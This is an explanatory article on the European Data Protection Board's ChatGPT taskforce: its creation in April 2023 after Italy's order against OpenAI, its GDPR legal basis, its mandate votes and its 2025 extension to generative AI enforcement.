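# The EDPB's ChatGPT Taskforce: its creation in April 2023 and its remit

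## Why ChatGPT fell to each national authority, and what Italy ordered

The ChatGPT taskforce is a group of officials from Europe's data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which those authorities work together, created it on 13 April 2023 so they could share information about their separate dealings with OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Two weeks earlier, Italy's authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and Spain's had then asked for a discussion at European level. European law's procedure for joint action on companies that operate in many countries did not cover OpenAI in 2023, because the company had no establishment in the EU.

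### The GDPR and the authorities that enforce it

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. It aims to protect people's fundamental rights, in particular the right to personal data protection, and to keep personal data moving freely inside the Union. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, which includes names on public web pages as well as card numbers.

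Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For ChatGPT, this was OpenAI. A controller needs one of six legal bases to process data. Three come up in the Italian case: the person's consent, a contract with the person, and the controller's "legitimate interest", which applies only if the person's rights do not outweigh it. The controller must also tell people what it does with their data, take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, and build these protections into its service from the start.

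Each EU country has at least one independent supervisory authority to enforce the GDPR (EDPB documents write "SA", others "DPA"). Italy's is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), and Spain's is the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD). Article 58 gives them all the same powers. An authority can demand information from a company, audit it and enter its premises. If it finds a problem, it can issue a warning or a reprimand, order the company to bring its processing into line with the law, or temporarily or permanently limit the processing, including by banning it. It can also fine the company. For the most serious classes of violation, the maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

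The EDPB consists of the heads of the national authorities, or their representatives, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. A country with several authorities, such as Germany, sends a joint representative. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also apply the GDPR, and their authorities take part without a vote, as does the European Commission. The Board decides in plenary, the meeting of all its members. It issues guidelines and opinions on how to interpret the GDPR and settles certain disputes between authorities, but it cannot investigate or fine a company.

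### How the one-stop-shop works

The starting rule, in Article 55, is that each authority exercises its powers on the territory of its own country. On that rule alone, a company serving the whole Union could face a separate case in every capital, with results that contradict one another. Articles 56 and 60 therefore provide a single procedure, the one-stop-shop, for "cross-border" processing: processing that a company carries out through establishments in several EU countries, or through one establishment but with substantial effects on people in several. It runs like this:

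1. The company has an establishment in the EU. This must be a real and lasting operation; paperwork is not enough. If there are several, the main one is normally the seat of the company's central administration in the Union.
2. The authority of the country with the main or only establishment becomes the lead authority, and the company deals with that authority alone. Authorities elsewhere whose residents the processing affects are "authorities concerned".
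3. The lead authority investigates, shares what is relevant with the authorities concerned, and sends them a draft decision.
4. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and they have two more weeks.
5. If nobody objects, the draft binds all of them and the lead authority adopts it. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the point in a binding decision.

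The other authorities can still act alone in limited circumstances. They may handle a purely local case if the lead authority leaves it to them, and in an emergency any of them can impose provisional measures for up to three months.

### A company without a lead authority

OpenAI released ChatGPT from California on 30 November 2022. The GDPR still applied, because it also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the Union. OpenAI later told the Garante that the GDPR had begun to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the service and taken it up. The Garante rejected this argument in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, the decision that closed its investigation. It reasoned that a free, easy-to-use online service was offered to Europeans from the first day they could reach it, which was the day of its release. The Garante's reading seems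 better, because under OpenAI's nobody could say when the company's duties began.

The one-stop-shop did not apply, though, because Article 56 requires an establishment in the Union and OpenAI had none until 15 February 2024. The general rule of Article 55 applied instead. The Garante pointed to EDPB-endorsed guidelines under which a controller with no EU establishment must deal, through a representative, with the authority of every member state in which it is active. Appointing a representative does not create an establishment. Every authority could therefore open its own investigation, with no lead authority. The authorities did not have to share draft decisions with each other, and none could force a Board vote by objecting to another's decision. Several opened investigations, according to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024).

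OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023, according to its account to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard its appeal against the Garante. But the Irish authority did not formally recognise the subsidiary as an establishment until 15 February 2024, ten months after the EDPB created the taskforce.

The Board had also said in a 2019 opinion that if a company gains an establishment while an authority has a case open against it, the case moves to the new lead authority and the steps already taken remain valid. This rule later determined what happened to the Italian fine.

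### The breach of 20 March and the order of 30 March

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other users' conversations. It also exposed the names and email addresses of some subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, along with the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante later said the bug affected 1.2 per cent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including 440 in Italy. There was no outside attack, and OpenAI fixed the bug the same day.

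A controller normally has 72 hours to report such a breach. OpenAI reported it to the Irish authority on 23 March, the day before it incorporated its Irish subsidiary, and assumed that the Irish authority would inform the others. That would have been correct for a company covered by the one-stop-shop. The Garante held that because OpenAI had no EU establishment, it had to separately notify every authority whose residents the breach had affected.

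On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order against OpenAI, and the authority announced it the next day. The announcement featured the breach prominently, as the English version in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* shows, and news agencies repeated it, including AGI in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). But the order itself, which Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* shows in two machine translations side by side, does not mention the breach. Stanzione started from media reports about how ChatGPT works and gave four grounds, each in a sentence or two.

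The first was that OpenAI gave no information to users or to the other people whose data it had collected. This was somewhat overstated, since OpenAI had a privacy policy dated 14 March 2023, which the Garante later examined. But OpenAI had published the policy only in English and placed it where people could not read it before entering their details to sign up. The policy also contained no information for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had gathered from the web.

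Stanzione also found no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data and using them to train the algorithms behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has claimed legitimate interest as its basis, both then and since. The earliest supporting document it could produce was a draft assessment dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch.

On accuracy, the Italian authority said that ChatGPT's answers do not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data about people. The authority's announcement mentioned tests, but the order contains no example of an inaccurate answer. Lastly, OpenAI's terms limited the service to people aged 13 and over, but OpenAI did not check users' ages. Younger children could therefore receive answers unsuited to their development and self-awareness.

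From this Stanzione concluded that OpenAI was violating five articles of the GDPR. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists them: Article 5 (basic principles, including accuracy), Article 6 (legal basis), Article 8 (children's consent), Article 13 (information to people from whom a company collects data) and Article 25 (data protection by design). The list does not include the articles on security or on reporting breaches. So the breach may have drawn the Garante's attention, and the authority later traced its inquiry to press reports of the bug, but the order was based on how the service ordinarily worked. Any other authority in Europe could have raised the same four points about the same product, which helps explain why the matter soon spread beyond Italy.

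The order was a "temporary limitation" of processing under Article 58(2)(f), pending the outcome of the investigation. It covered all personal data of people in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and disobeying the order could bring a criminal penalty under Italian law as well as a fine under the GDPR. Stanzione issued the order alone under an internal rule for urgent cases. It would lapse unless the Garante's four-member panel ratified it within 30 days, which the panel did on 8 April.

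OpenAI responded to the order by cutting off access for users in Italy, although the order did not require it to block a website. In a statement that appears in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, OpenAI has since described the measure as an order to stop offering ChatGPT there, which is not quite what it was. Blocking users in Italy stopped new data coming from them, but it could do little for Italians whose details were already in the training material.

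### The conditions of 11 April and the return of the service

OpenAI wrote on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its managers spoke to the panel by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the limitation. The panel answered with a second order, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, which contained nine measures.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
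|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it processes data to train its algorithms, and what rights they have | 30 April 2023 |
| 2. Give people in Italy, users or not, a tool to object to the processing of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from third parties | 30 April 2023 |
| 3. Give them a tool to have false personal data in ChatGPT's output corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April 2023 |
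| 4. Link to the notice where people can read it before they register | 30 April 2023 |
| 5. Drop contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April 2023 |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object to training on their data | 30 April 2023 |
| 7. Ask all users in Italy for their age when the service returned, and turn away minors | 30 April 2023 |
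| 8. Submit a plan for age verification, to keep out children under 13 and minors without parental consent | Plan by 31 May 2023, in operation from 30 September 2023 |
| 9. Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May 2023 |

Italy's limitation was still in force on 13 April, when the taskforce was created two days after this order, and people in Italy still had no access to ChatGPT. Under the panel's order, the limitation would be suspended only once OpenAI had met measures 1 to 7. The Garante's press notice, *ChatGPT* (2023), included that condition in its headline, but some press reports on the taskforce's creation wrongly stated that Italy had already lifted the limitation.

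OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven measures, and the service resumed the same day. According to the Garante's account of that letter, the company had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis for training and posted forms for objecting or requesting erasure. It could promise only further research into correcting false statements about people, with erasure as the fallback. Its age gate relied on the birth date new users entered and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who declared that a parent had agreed, although measure 7 referred to excluding minors. The Garante still let the service resume but kept the investigation open. In May it objected strongly when OpenAI launched the information campaign without first agreeing the content.

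On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI for failing to report the breach to it, training without first identifying a legal basis, and shortcomings in transparency, age checks and the campaign. OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge held that the Garante had opened the sanctions case lawfully in January 2024 but should have handed it to the Irish authority once OpenAI had its establishment in Ireland the following month.

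## Spain's request and the decision of 13 April 2023

The Garante had acted against OpenAI without waiting for anyone else. Spain's authority, the AEPD, first asked the EDPB to put ChatGPT on the agenda of its next plenary, and announced its own case only on the day the plenary met.

### The request

In an email quoted in Reuters' *Spain's data regulator asks EU data protection committee to evaluate ChatGPT issues* (11 April), an agency spokesperson wrote that worldwide processing that may significantly affect people's rights requires "coordinated decisions at European level". The agency therefore wanted ChatGPT on the agenda so that the authorities could act in a harmonised way under the GDPR.

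At that stage the AEPD did not accuse OpenAI of any wrongdoing. It argued that OpenAI offered the same product across Europe, so a different answer from each authority would make little sense. The one-stop-shop procedure rests on much the same reasoning. The agency wrote in its annual report, *Memoria anual 2023*, that the authorities needed another way to coordinate because that procedure did not yet cover OpenAI.

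Published accounts differ on when Spain made the request. iubenda's *Spain's Data Protection Agency Requests EU Assess ChatGPT's Privacy Risks* dates it to 11 April, Techzine's *Spain asks EU privacy board to review OpenAI's ChatGPT* says "this week", and Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro (2023), in *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT*, put it at the beginning of April. iubenda and Techzine probably mistook the date of the Reuters story for the date of the request. Techzine cites Reuters, which reported only that the agency told it about the request on Tuesday.

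The best evidence for the date of the request is the Spanish agency's own statement of Thursday 13 April, reported in Telecinco's *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT* (2023). The agency said it had made the request "la semana pasada" (last week), and Catalan News' *Spain's data protection agency investigating ChatGPT creators OpenAI* (2023) reports the same. The agency did not give the exact day, but "last week" puts the request between Monday 3 and Sunday 9 April, at most nine days after the Garante announced its order.

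Before the plenary, the EDPB told Reuters that it could not share information about its meetings and that national investigations were a matter for the national authorities. Two days before the plenary, Reuters still could not tell whether the members would discuss ChatGPT.

### An Italian item on the agenda

The EDPB discussed ChatGPT at its 78th plenary, but the agenda item did not mention Spain. The published agenda (EDPB, 2023) lists it last, under "Any other business", as "IT SA Update: ChatGPT", meaning an update from Italy's supervisory authority. It follows the formalities and a dispute about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States, which the Board had to settle by a binding decision. The members adopted the draft agenda unchanged, so the ChatGPT item was already on it when the meeting began.

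A common claim is that the Board created the taskforce at Spain's request. According to The Standard CIO's *ChatGPT bajo escrutinio e investigacion de la UE* (2023), the Spanish request put the debate on the agenda, which is plausible. But Italy also had reasons to report to its colleagues. Its order was two weeks old, and the Garante's panel had set OpenAI nine conditions two days before the meeting. The item's place under "Any other business" suggests a late addition, which would fit either explanation.

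The agency had asked for an agenda item, but the claim seems to have grown as others repeated it. The Reuters headline described a request to "evaluate" ChatGPT, which sounds more like an investigation than anything the Board has the power to carry out. Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro wrote that Spain had called for ChatGPT to be a priority topic for joint European action. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2023) went further the day after the plenary, writing that the agency had brought the need for a joint discussion to the meeting and that "as a result" the Board had started a working group.

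Even CECU did not write that Spain had proposed a taskforce. Nor did the AEPD, either in its statement of 13 April as Telecinco reported it or in its annual report, where it wrote only that the plenary decided to create the taskforce. The omission from the annual report is some evidence that Spain did not propose it, because the agency readily mentions its part in the Board's work elsewhere in the report. It coordinates one of the EDPB's expert subgroups, the standing groups in which authorities' staff prepare documents for the plenary, and it was lead author or co-author of several texts the Board published that year.

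Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023) does not credit Spain with the idea either, and presents the decision as following Italy's "unilateral move". The evidence supports less than the common account, showing only that Spain asked for a discussion and that the members decided on a taskforce after hearing from Italy.

### What the members decided

The final minutes, the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), are dated 24 May 2023. The members met remotely. All 27 national authorities of the EU countries attended, along with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authorities of Iceland and Norway, the European Commission and the Board's secretariat. Spain appears in the minutes only in the attendance list, and Liechtenstein's authority does not appear at all.

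The Board declared its discussions of Facebook and ChatGPT confidential under its rules of procedure, so the minutes record outcomes and almost nothing about who argued for what. They do not identify who first proposed the taskforce, though it could have been the Spanish representative.

The discussion of ChatGPT takes up five sentences of the minutes. The Italian authority gave an update on the actions it had taken, but the minutes don't give details. The members then discussed why they should exchange information and cooperate on "this type of actions", with the aim of enforcing the GDPR consistently and streamlining enforcement.

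Their concern about consistency is understandable, because on the day of the meeting OpenAI was under an order not to process the data of people in Italy, while people elsewhere in the Union continued to use the same service. Streamlining addresses a more practical problem, since several authorities investigating one company could send it much the same questions, and each would have to work out for itself how the product functioned.

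The members decided to launch "a dedicated task force" to exchange information and encourage cooperation on possible enforcement actions concerning ChatGPT. The secretariat was to contact the authorities and recruit participants from those interested.

The last of the five sentences records a separate decision. The members agreed to prepare a mandate on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or other content, so that they could assign the subject to one of the expert subgroups. They launched the taskforce at the meeting but still had to prepare the subgroup's mandate. The taskforce would deal with enforcement concerning ChatGPT, while a subgroup would take on generative AI in general.

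The minutes record no vote on either decision, although they do for the Facebook dispute, where 27 EU members were in favour and one abstained. That total of 28 matches the number of national authorities plus the Supervisor. Iceland and Norway were also in favour, and the secretariat listed their votes separately.

One likely reason for the difference is that the Facebook decision bound the Irish authority and had consequences for a named company, whereas the taskforce was a group for sharing information and bound nobody. Members could have set it up by general agreement. But the lack of a count does not prove that every authority supported the taskforce, and calling the decision unanimous would require other evidence.

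### What the press release left out

The EDPB (2023) announced the taskforce the same day in a press release that was mostly about Facebook. Gizmodo described the part about ChatGPT as a brief, two-sentence statement. The Board said that its members had discussed Italy's recent enforcement action against OpenAI, and that the taskforce's purpose was to foster cooperation and exchange information on possible enforcement actions by data protection authorities.

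All of this agrees with the minutes, but the Board left out the members' reasons, which were consistency and streamlining, and did not mention that the secretariat would look for volunteers. It also left out Spain's request, so anyone wanting to connect that request with the taskforce had to rely on the AEPD's own statement.

The most important omission from the press release was the plan for a mandate on generative AI. Reuters, which knew only about the taskforce, called it "a potentially important first step toward a common policy" on privacy rules for AI. That was a reasonable reading of the release, but judging by the minutes, the members seem to have intended to give the general subject to an expert subgroup. The Board may have preferred not to announce a mandate that nobody had yet written, but the omission made the taskforce look like its whole response to generative AI. The final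 minutes, which correct that impression, came almost six weeks later.

### Spain's own investigation

The AEPD issued its statement after the plenary's decision, since the statement included the news of the taskforce. In it, the agency also announced that it had begun a preliminary investigation (*actuaciones previas de investigación*) into OpenAI, on its own initiative, over a possible breach of data protection law.

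A preliminary investigation is a fact-finding stage that may lead to a penalty. In one case from the agency's annual report, a person had complained about marketing calls from a company that knew their energy consumption. The preliminary investigation traced the data back through two other companies to a third, which the agency fined 2,000 euros for processing the data without a legal basis.

The announcement about OpenAI was much vaguer than the Garante's order. As Telecinco reported it, the agency did not specify which rules OpenAI might have broken, and it did not restrict the service. The agency also said it supported innovative technologies such as AI, provided that their development fully complied with the law.

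The Spanish agency, which had just asked for a common European approach, opened a national case on the same day. It explained that it was acting "in parallel", using its own powers as a national authority while coordinating with its counterparts through the Board. It made the same point in a tweet that King (2023) reproduced.

It had little legal choice, because OpenAI had no lead authority and only the national authorities could investigate the company. The taskforce would also have had little information to exchange if none of its members had opened a case. CECU welcomed the Spanish investigation.

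The agency continued to discuss ChatGPT with other authorities during 2023. At a meeting in May, it discussed ChatGPT's data protection implications, among other subjects, with the regional authorities of Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia. The agency's annual report also lists a coordinated action on AI and ChatGPT by the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, under cooperation with Latin America.

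The investigation does not seem to have led to a public decision against OpenAI. The agency's annual report for 2023 mentions OpenAI's new establishment, so the agency must have finished it after 15 February 2024. Even then, the agency wrote that the authorities would have to take decisions on ChatGPT "en un futuro" (in the future). Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices* (2023), an entry in an online tracker of regulation, lists the case as "under deliberation", and its timeline contains only the announcement of 13 April 2023.

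The most likely explanation is OpenAI's move to Ireland. If the Spanish investigation was still open in February 2024, the AEPD should have handed it over to the Irish authority under the Board's 2019 opinion. The Rome court later held that the Garante should have done the same with its own investigation.

At least one other case went to the Irish authority. The privacy organisation noyb had complained to Norway's authority after ChatGPT produced a false claim that a man had murdered two of his children. According to noyb's log of the case, the Irish authority was leading it by 30 June 2025. Spain's case may also have gone to the Irish authority, but neither authority appears to have announced a transfer, and the AEPD could also have closed the file without publishing anything.

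## The taskforce's remit, members and powers

The taskforce's first mandate, a single sentence in the minutes of 13 April 2023, was for authorities to exchange information and "foster cooperation on possible enforcement actions" concerning ChatGPT. The minutes set no deadline, list no tasks and do not require the taskforce to report back to the plenary.

### What the wording allowed

To exchange information, an authority with a case against OpenAI could tell the others what it had asked the company and pass on the answers. Italy's Garante had already been in contact with OpenAI, so an authority just starting a case could save time by asking the Garante first.

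Cooperation could go beyond exchanging information. Authorities might agree on common questions for the company, or on a shared view of what the law required, but only as far as each was willing to go. Because the remit covered "possible" enforcement actions, authorities could take part without having opened a case or committing to open one.

The GDPR does not mention taskforces. Under Article 70(1)(u), the Board's tasks include promoting cooperation and the exchange of information between authorities, and the taskforce's mandate closely follows that wording. Article 72 lets the Board organise its own work, so the members could set up the taskforce under existing powers and gained no new ones from it.

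Articles 25 to 28 of the EDPB's *Rules of Procedure* (2022) deal with expert subgroups and do not mention taskforces. In practice the Board seems to treat the two alike. In its best practices for plenary meetings, the EDPB (2025) cites those articles and covers subgroup and taskforce meetings together. In December 2025 the members also reviewed the mandates of both under an annual review requirement that, in the 2022 rules, applies only to subgroups.

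Only the Chair or at least three members can propose a new subgroup. If this rule also applied to the ChatGPT taskforce, Spain could not formally have proposed it alone.

Under the rules, a majority in the taskforce also could not have imposed a position even on the group's own minority. Members of a group must look for consensus. If they cannot find it, a majority of those present can send the document to the plenary, with the dissenting views described, and the plenary decides.

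The authorities routinely exchange information informally. The EDPB's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, counts 4,200 cases of voluntary assistance that year, against 376 formal requests for mutual assistance under Article 61 of the GDPR. The taskforce mainly added a standing group in which several authorities could discuss one company.

### No power to bind, and the Meta decision

The taskforce could not open a case, demand documents from OpenAI, order it to change anything or fine it, because the Board itself lacks these powers and so could not give them to a working group. The taskforce also could not bind its members. An authority could reject legitimate interest as a basis for training even if all the others accepted it.

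Earlier in the same plenary, the members had used a much stronger power, which the Board has when the one-stop-shop applies. Meta runs Facebook in Europe through an Irish company, so the Irish authority led the case about Facebook's data transfers. The Board settled the dispute over the Irish authority's draft decision with a binding decision under Article 65.

In that decision, the members specified that the order to bring the processing into compliance would take effect on the day the Irish authority notified Meta of its final decision. The Board also instructed the Irish authority to impose a fine, which the Irish draft had not included. In May 2023 the Board announced a fine of 1.2 billion euros.

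Meta has asked the EU's General Court to annul the binding decision, and the EDPB still listed the case as ongoing in its annual report for 2025. A company would struggle to bring such a case against a taskforce's work. A taskforce's views carry less legal weight than the EDPB's formal opinions, and in April 2025 the same court ruled that Meta's action against one of those opinions was inadmissible. Meta has appealed that ruling.

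The Board had a stronger tool for ChatGPT that did not depend on a lead authority. Under Article 64, any authority can request an opinion on a matter that affects several countries. If an authority does not follow the opinion, the Board can issue a binding decision. But an opinion can take up to fourteen weeks, and it suits a defined legal question better than an investigation in which authorities are still collecting facts.

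### Members and coordinators

Membership was voluntary, as it is in the expert subgroups, which an authority joins by notifying the Board. The EDPB does not appear to have published a list of the taskforce's members. Its web page on subgroups and taskforces gives their mandates but does not name their members.

The minutes do not support the claim, made by at least one law firm, that every EU authority belonged to the taskforce. The idea may have come from the full attendance at the April plenary, but attending did not make an authority a member. The minutes of the January 2024 plenary also distinguish the "taskforce members", who had agreed to write a report, from the EDPB members who voted on the mandate.

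The law firm could still be right, because voluntary schemes sometimes attract nearly every authority. For example, 32 authorities took part in the Board's 2025 joint action on the right to erasure. Without a list of members, the only safe conclusion is that the taskforce consisted of volunteers. The most likely members are Italy and Spain, which both had open cases.

The agenda for the EDPB's meeting of 24 May 2023 includes the designation of coordinators for the ChatGPT taskforce but does not name them (EDPB, 2023). In an expert subgroup, the coordinator chairs the meetings neutrally, sends out the agenda and makes sure every item falls within the mandate. The Board appoints coordinators for two years and can renew the term.

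### The vote of January 2024

By the start of 2024, ChatGPT had competitors in Europe, such as Google's chatbot Bard, which had launched in the EU in July 2023. On 16 January 2024, the members considered whether the taskforce should cover such products too.

They had before them a note that clarified the existing mandate. The minutes, the EDPB's *89th Plenary meeting* (2024), do not reproduce it, but the taskforce's report of May 2024 lists three tasks:

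- exchanging information about the authorities' dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement activities concerning ChatGPT;
- helping the authorities coordinate their public communication about that enforcement;
- quickly identifying the issues on which they needed a common approach.

The 2023 wording had not mentioned public communication. Identifying common issues was the most ambitious task, because it moved the group beyond exchanging information and towards the substance of the law. But the group only had to list the issues, and each authority remained free to ignore any common approach that emerged.

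Seventeen EU members voted to keep the mandate as clarified, ten voted to extend it to other generative AI tools, and one abstained. Among the authorities of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, one favoured keeping the mandate and two favoured extending it. The decision to keep the mandate included the idea of a public report on the taskforce's activities, which its members had already agreed to limit to ChatGPT.

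Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’* reported that the authorities voted 18 to 12 against the extension, but the valid count was 17 to 10. The newspaper seems to have included the three non-EU authorities, one of which was against and two in favour. Those authorities have no vote, which is why the rules of procedure require the secretariat to record their positions separately.

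Business Post called this a slim majority. The Board counts majorities against all 28 members entitled to vote, so the decision needed 15 votes and received 17. The word "powers" in the headline is also misleading, because the extension would have given the taskforce more products to discuss but no new authority.

The minutes give no reasons for the vote. One plausible reason is that Google already had a lead authority in Ireland under the one-stop-shop, and a taskforce on its chatbot could have interfered with that authority's role. The minority could reasonably have argued that chatbots raise much the same legal questions whoever makes them.

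The members confirmed the taskforce's mandate, which was limited to ChatGPT, 30 days before the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's establishment. From then on, the one-stop-shop covered OpenAI, the only company in the taskforce's remit.

At the same meeting, the members unanimously asked the expert subgroups on key provisions and on technology to prepare a request for the general mandate on generative AI that they had planned nine months earlier. This guidance work has stayed separate from the taskforce. The Board adopted an opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. It adopted guidelines on web scraping for generative AI on 7 July 2026. It set a deadline of 30 October for comments on the guidelines, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026).

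### DeepSeek and the extension of 2025

The members changed their approach a year later, again after Italy had acted alone. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to limit their processing of Italian users' data. The plenary discussed the case twelve days later. According to the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), other authorities were also looking into DeepSeek, and one mentioned complaints from noyb about transfers of personal data to China.

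The members concluded that the ChatGPT taskforce should cover "AI enforcement" and be the forum for coordination on DeepSeek. The minutes record no vote. In the headline of its press release, the EDPB (2025) said it was creating a taskforce on AI enforcement, but in the text it said it was extending the existing one.

They also decided to set up a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters. According to the minutes, it would not limit any authority's power to act, so Italy could issue another order on its own. According to the following month's minutes, the EDPB's *103rd Plenary meeting* (2025), each authority could appoint up to two people to the team. They would contact each other quickly, probably through a messaging app that a data protection officer would assess first. The team was to help authorities support each other and present a united front, while other groups handled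 the substance of cases. The members agreed to a six-month pilot.

At the March plenary, members also adopted the taskforce's new mandate and narrowed it in two ways. One member suggested that part of the text should refer to "generative AI", and nobody objected. The taskforce's coordinator explained that its exchanges should focus on controllers with no establishment in the European Economic Area, whose cases fall outside the one-stop-shop. The proposed new name was the Generative AI Enforcement Task Force.

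The new mandate focused on companies that, like OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, had no establishment in the EU. It was narrower than the proposal members rejected in January 2024, which covered other generative AI tools in general. This difference supports the idea that many members had been reluctant to interfere with cases that already had a lead authority. The extension also gave the taskforce work to do now that OpenAI had an Irish establishment.

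The taskforce's new focus largely excludes OpenAI, the company for which the EDPB's members created it. If someone in Portugal complains about ChatGPT today, the Irish authority should lead the case, and the Portuguese authority can object to its draft decision. That right gives Portugal more influence over the outcome than the taskforce did, but the pace of the case depends heavily on Ireland.

It is less clear how strictly the focus applies. In March 2025 the coordinator said only that exchanges "should focus" on companies without a European establishment. The EDPB went further in its annual report, writing that the substance of the exchanges relates to such companies. But the mandate on the Board's website covers investigations into generative AI without this limit, so it would not stop the Irish authority from telling the group about a case against OpenAI.

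The taskforce now covers more products than in 2024, but the mandate on the website no longer includes identifying issues that need a common approach. The Board may have decided that such legal questions belong in its opinions and guidelines, where the plenary can formally adopt a position. The taskforce still exchanges information and helps coordinate public communication, which now extends to enforcement concerning AI in general. It is also to prepare a public report.

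### The missing coordinator

At the plenary of 2 and 3 December 2025, the Chair reminded members that the extended taskforce "still needed" a coordinator and asked anyone interested to contact the secretariat, according to the minutes (EDPB, 2026). The taskforce had a coordinator in March 2025, who presented the new mandate. The minutes do not explain the vacancy, but a two-year term starting in May 2023 would have ended in May 2025, so the first coordinator may have left then without a successor.

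The problem extended beyond AI. In February 2026 the EDPB (2026) was also looking for coordinators for its cooperation and enforcement subgroups, with the secretariat as a fallback. It filled the cooperation post in May, but in June the enforcement subgroup still had one coordinator and was looking for a second, as the EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026) show. Authorities have to release their own staff for these jobs, and several had told the February plenary that they lacked the resources to handle complaints.

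The minutes of the February, April, May and June 2026 plenaries do not mention the AI taskforce's vacancy. Someone may have filled it, or the Chair may have stopped raising it in plenary. The Board does not appear to have announced an appointment.

The taskforce has not been formally dissolved. The Board's website still listed it in August 2026, as one of only two taskforces, but there is little public sign that it is active. In its annual report for 2025, the Board described the taskforce's scope but mentioned no meeting, case or report. In June 2026, when the Spanish authority had findings about third-party trackers in generative AI services and expected complaints to follow, it presented the findings to the plenary.

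## Early reactions and the report of May 2024

Few people who commented on ChatGPT in April 2023 said much about the taskforce, which the EDPB had announced in two sentences. Most were reacting to Italy's order. The usual view among the authorities was that they should question OpenAI before restricting anything.

### Questions before bans

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, told the newspaper Handelsblatt in comments published on 3 April that Germany could "in principle" take the same action as Italy. According to VOA, he added that this would be a matter for the German states, and did not outline any plans. Ten days later, Reuters reported only that Kelber had said Germany could follow Italy. This shorter version makes the remark sound like a warning that Kelber could carry out himself, but in Germany the state authorities supervise private companies such as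 OpenAI.

VOA reported that the German, French and Irish authorities had by then approached the Garante about its order, and that the Irish authority intended to coordinate with all its EU counterparts. Sweden's authority had no plans for a ban and had not contacted Italy.

On the day of the April plenary, France's authority, the CNIL, announced that it was looking into five complaints about ChatGPT (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*). One came from a member of parliament, Eric Bothorel. The CNIL had less choice than the Italian and Spanish authorities, which acted on their own initiative, because the GDPR requires an authority to handle the complaints it receives.

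The German state authorities coordinated their examination through their national conference. Thuringia's data protection authority explained the approach in a press release on 14 April. Its commissioner, Lutz Hasse, wanted to know where OpenAI's data came from, how the algorithms worked and whether third parties with commercial interests received any of the data. Hasse believed the rule of law required asking the company first, and he warned against hasty assessments.

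Schleswig-Holstein published the states' questions on 19 April, according to DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*. OpenAI had until 11 June to answer. The state's commissioner, Marit Hansen, told AFP that the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. They were particularly concerned about children's data, according to AFP's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* (2023).

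Dieter Kugelmann, the German commissioner for Rhineland-Palatinate and a member of the new taskforce, called Italy's action legally "risky and on shaky ground", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT: German data protection authorities take action against OpenAI*. But he also said that ChatGPT would face a ban if OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data. He therefore disagreed with Italy mostly about timing, because he wanted OpenAI's answers before any restriction.

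On 24 April, eleven days after the plenary, the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg said it was coordinating with the taskforce and working towards a uniform European approach, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA statement on request to OpenAI*. Rhineland-Palatinate's authority made a similar statement the same day.

The German authorities' approach was slow, though. OpenAI's answers raised further questions, as the law firm Loschelder explained in *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023). In October, Rhineland-Palatinate sent OpenAI another 79 questions, some about sensitive data such as race, religion and health, according to IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023). Italy's order may have been legally riskier, but within four weeks it had led to a public notice, objection forms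 and an age gate.

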